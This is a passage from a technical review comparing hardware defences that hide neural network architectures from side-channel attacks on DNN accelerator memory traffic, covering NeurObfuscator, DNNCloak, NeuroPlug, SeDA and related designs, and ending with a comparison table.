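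*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) changes the network itself before it runs. It makes eight kinds of change that affect the trace but not the network's outputs. For example, it can surround a 1×1 filter with zeros to make a 3×3 filter, or divide one convolution into several smaller ones. It can also duplicate some of a layer's filters and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, or insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged.

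Dividing a convolution into four adds between 38% and 49% to that layer's running time, and inserting a layer full of zeros adds between 70% and 130%. The tool therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best solutions so far, to choose which layers to change while keeping the total running time within a limit.

Li and colleagues tested the tool on two commercial GPUs against the same kind of sequence predictor that Hu and colleagues used in their attack. Before the disguise, the best predictors made almost no mistakes. After changes that added 2% to ResNet-18's running time, the predicted sequence differed from the original by 44 layers. In a separate test, also with a 2% overhead, a predictor estimated 207 input and 93 output channels for a layer that had 64 and 128.

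These results show that the disguise confuses predictors trained on ordinary networks. The tool also picked the changes that confused those predictors most, then used the same predictors to measure its success. The source code is public, so an attacker could disguise thousands of random networks and train a new predictor on them, which would be a much harder test of the disguise.

Che and Wang object that even if the disguise succeeds, an attacker could recover the disguised architecture and use that instead, because the disguised network gives the same answers as the original.

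The objection is sound if the attacker only wants a good classifier. A network with extra filters or layers can represent anything the original can, and in the ResNet-18 example it would run only 2% slower. The attacker would have to train either network. The disguise gives more protection if the owner wants to hide a particular design choice, such as the number of filters in each layer.

DNNCloak partly avoids this problem because its false boundaries do not describe a useful network. An attacker who copies them gets the poor accuracy that Che and Wang measured. But an attacker who removes the false boundaries gets the original architecture, whereas one who realises that NeurObfuscator has disguised a network still has to work out which layers are unnecessary.

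### Using compression as a disguise

Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that most earlier defences share a basic weakness. If a layer transfers $X$ bytes and the defence adds $N$ bytes of dummy data, the attacker observes $X + N$. Since $X$ is the same in every run, she can repeat the run until she knows the average or minimum total. To find $X$, she then needs only the average or minimum $N$, which an insider could reveal if it is built into the chip. In one example, a defence adds an average of 22,400 to the first layer of VGG-16, and subtracting that number from the average total gives the true size.

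This criticism applies best to noise whose settings are fixed in hardware. NeurObfuscator chooses different changes for each network, so an insider would have to reveal the choices for that network.

Knowledge of similar networks can narrow the search further. Most feature maps are square, for instance, so an attacker can ignore other shapes. Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke all the earlier defences they examined, including the boundary shuffle, NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak, by combining repeated runs, inside information and such patterns. They needed at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take eight to ten hours on a real chip.

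Their own defence, NeuroPlug, compresses the data as well as adding noise, so the attacker observes

$$Y = CX + N$$

where $C$ is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. This fraction depends on the values in each feature map, so the chip's designers do not know it in advance and cannot leak it. The owner stores the noise settings with the encrypted model instead of building them into the chip.

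The accelerator packs the compressed data into 60-kilobyte bins, leaves some space empty and transfers only whole bins. It takes the same time to process each bin. A feature map of 802,816 bytes that shrinks to a quarter of its size fills four bins. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that networks compress by a factor of 1.5 to 40, so an attacker who saw four bins could infer only that the original size was between about 250,000 and 9.6 million bytes.

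The first layer needs extra protection because the attacker chooses the image and can estimate how well it compresses. NeuroPlug adds dummy data to that layer before compressing it.

Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that compression makes the attacker's search about $10^{70}$ times larger, even after she has removed as much noise as possible. They assume that she ranks the possible sizes of each layer using compression ratios from nine public networks, then tries them in order of probability. They multiply the numbers of guesses for all the layers together because she can check a guess only by training the complete network.

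This test is more demanding than those the earlier defences faced, but the multiplication treats each layer as a separate choice. Real architectures follow patterns. VGG networks, for example, tend to halve the width of a feature map and double its depth as they go deeper. An attacker who ranked complete architectures, starting with public ones and their close relatives, might need far fewer guesses. The calculation also assumes she knows where each layer begins and ends, so the $10^{70}$ figure doesn't measure whether NeuroPlug hides the number of layers. Bypass connections remain visible because the accelerator must reread an older feature map, although the attacker may struggle to tell which layer produced it.

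In simulations, DNNCloak was about 15% slower than NeuroPlug. Compression offsets much of the slowdown from NeuroPlug's protection, as it does for DNNCloak. Compression alone made the simulated accelerator 2.52 times as fast as one with neither compression nor protection, so comparing NeuroPlug with an uncompressed baseline would again understate how much the protection slows the accelerator.

### Designs that protect only the data

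Recent designs for secure accelerators have much smaller reported overheads, but they encrypt data and detect tampering without hiding the memory accesses. The main source of this overhead is integrity tags, short codes that reveal whether someone has altered a block of data. An eight-byte tag for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic.

*SeDA* reduces this overhead by combining the tags for all the blocks in a layer. In simulations, it added 0.12% to the memory traffic of a server accelerator and 0.03% to that of a smaller device, and slowed both by less than 1%. Protection modelled on Intel's older enclaves slowed them by more than 20%. *SeDA* does not claim to conceal addresses, and its security model excludes physical side channels that reveal architectures, such as power use.

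In a later paper, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, much of the same team state more explicitly that inferring an architecture is outside their security objectives (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026). They point out that knowing the architecture does not help an attacker decrypt or alter the data. They also suggest that keeping integrity tags on the chip makes traffic analysis harder, because fewer tags cross the bus. However, the attack uses the reads and writes of the feature maps, which still cross the bus.

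If the chip stores one tag per layer in external memory, as *SeDA* does in its simulations, the tag accesses might create a new cue, because an observer who could recognise them would know when each layer ended.

There is similar confusion about NPUFort, an earlier design that encrypts the accelerator's instructions and its most sensitive feature maps. Liu and colleagues write in their 2021 survey that NPUFort prevents an attacker from learning a network's structure, but Shrivastava and Sarangi list its memory access pattern as a remaining leak. Their assessment is more convincing because the addresses stay visible.

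Even a defence that controls memory accesses may not protect the architecture. *TENNOR* (2026) aims to run neural networks obliviously inside a trusted execution environment. It defines a computation as oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as input length and fixed parameters. If the architecture counts as public, an ordinary CNN on an accelerator that does not skip zeros already meets this definition, although its accesses still reveal the layers.

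Two other recent defences, *PermuteV* (2025) and *ShuffleV* (2025), protect processors against attacks that use electromagnetic emissions. Neither is designed for separate accelerators with external memory. The papers cite Liu and colleagues' shuffle and a later scheme by Luo and colleagues, who varied the scheduling of work on VTA, an open-source accelerator.

### The defences compared

The costs below are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different networks, hardware and baselines.

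| Defence | Cues hidden | Adaptive attacker tested | Overhead | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary shuffle | Exact position of each layer boundary | Yes, with one trace and only upper limits on data sizes | 4.5–39.3% more memory accesses on average | Order of the shuffled addresses only |
| DNNCloak | Real boundaries, part of each footprint, access rates and filter locations | No, only a count of possible groupings and retraining of literal copies | 26% more memory cycles, or 14% fewer with compression | None for the architecture |
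| NeurObfuscator | Original layer sequence and dimensions | No, the reported scores come from predictors trained on ordinary networks | 2% longer running time for ResNet-18 | Same answers as the original network, but no proof of secrecy |
| NeuroPlug | Data volume, distance between writes and reads, and timing | Yes, with repeated runs, inside information and knowledge of similar networks | DNNCloak about 15% slower | Estimated search space, based on assumed compression ratios |
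| *SeDA* | None | Not applicable | Less than 1% slower | Encryption and detection of tampering |
| Xuan and colleagues | None | Not applicable | 12.3% faster than earlier secure designs | Encryption and detection of tampering |
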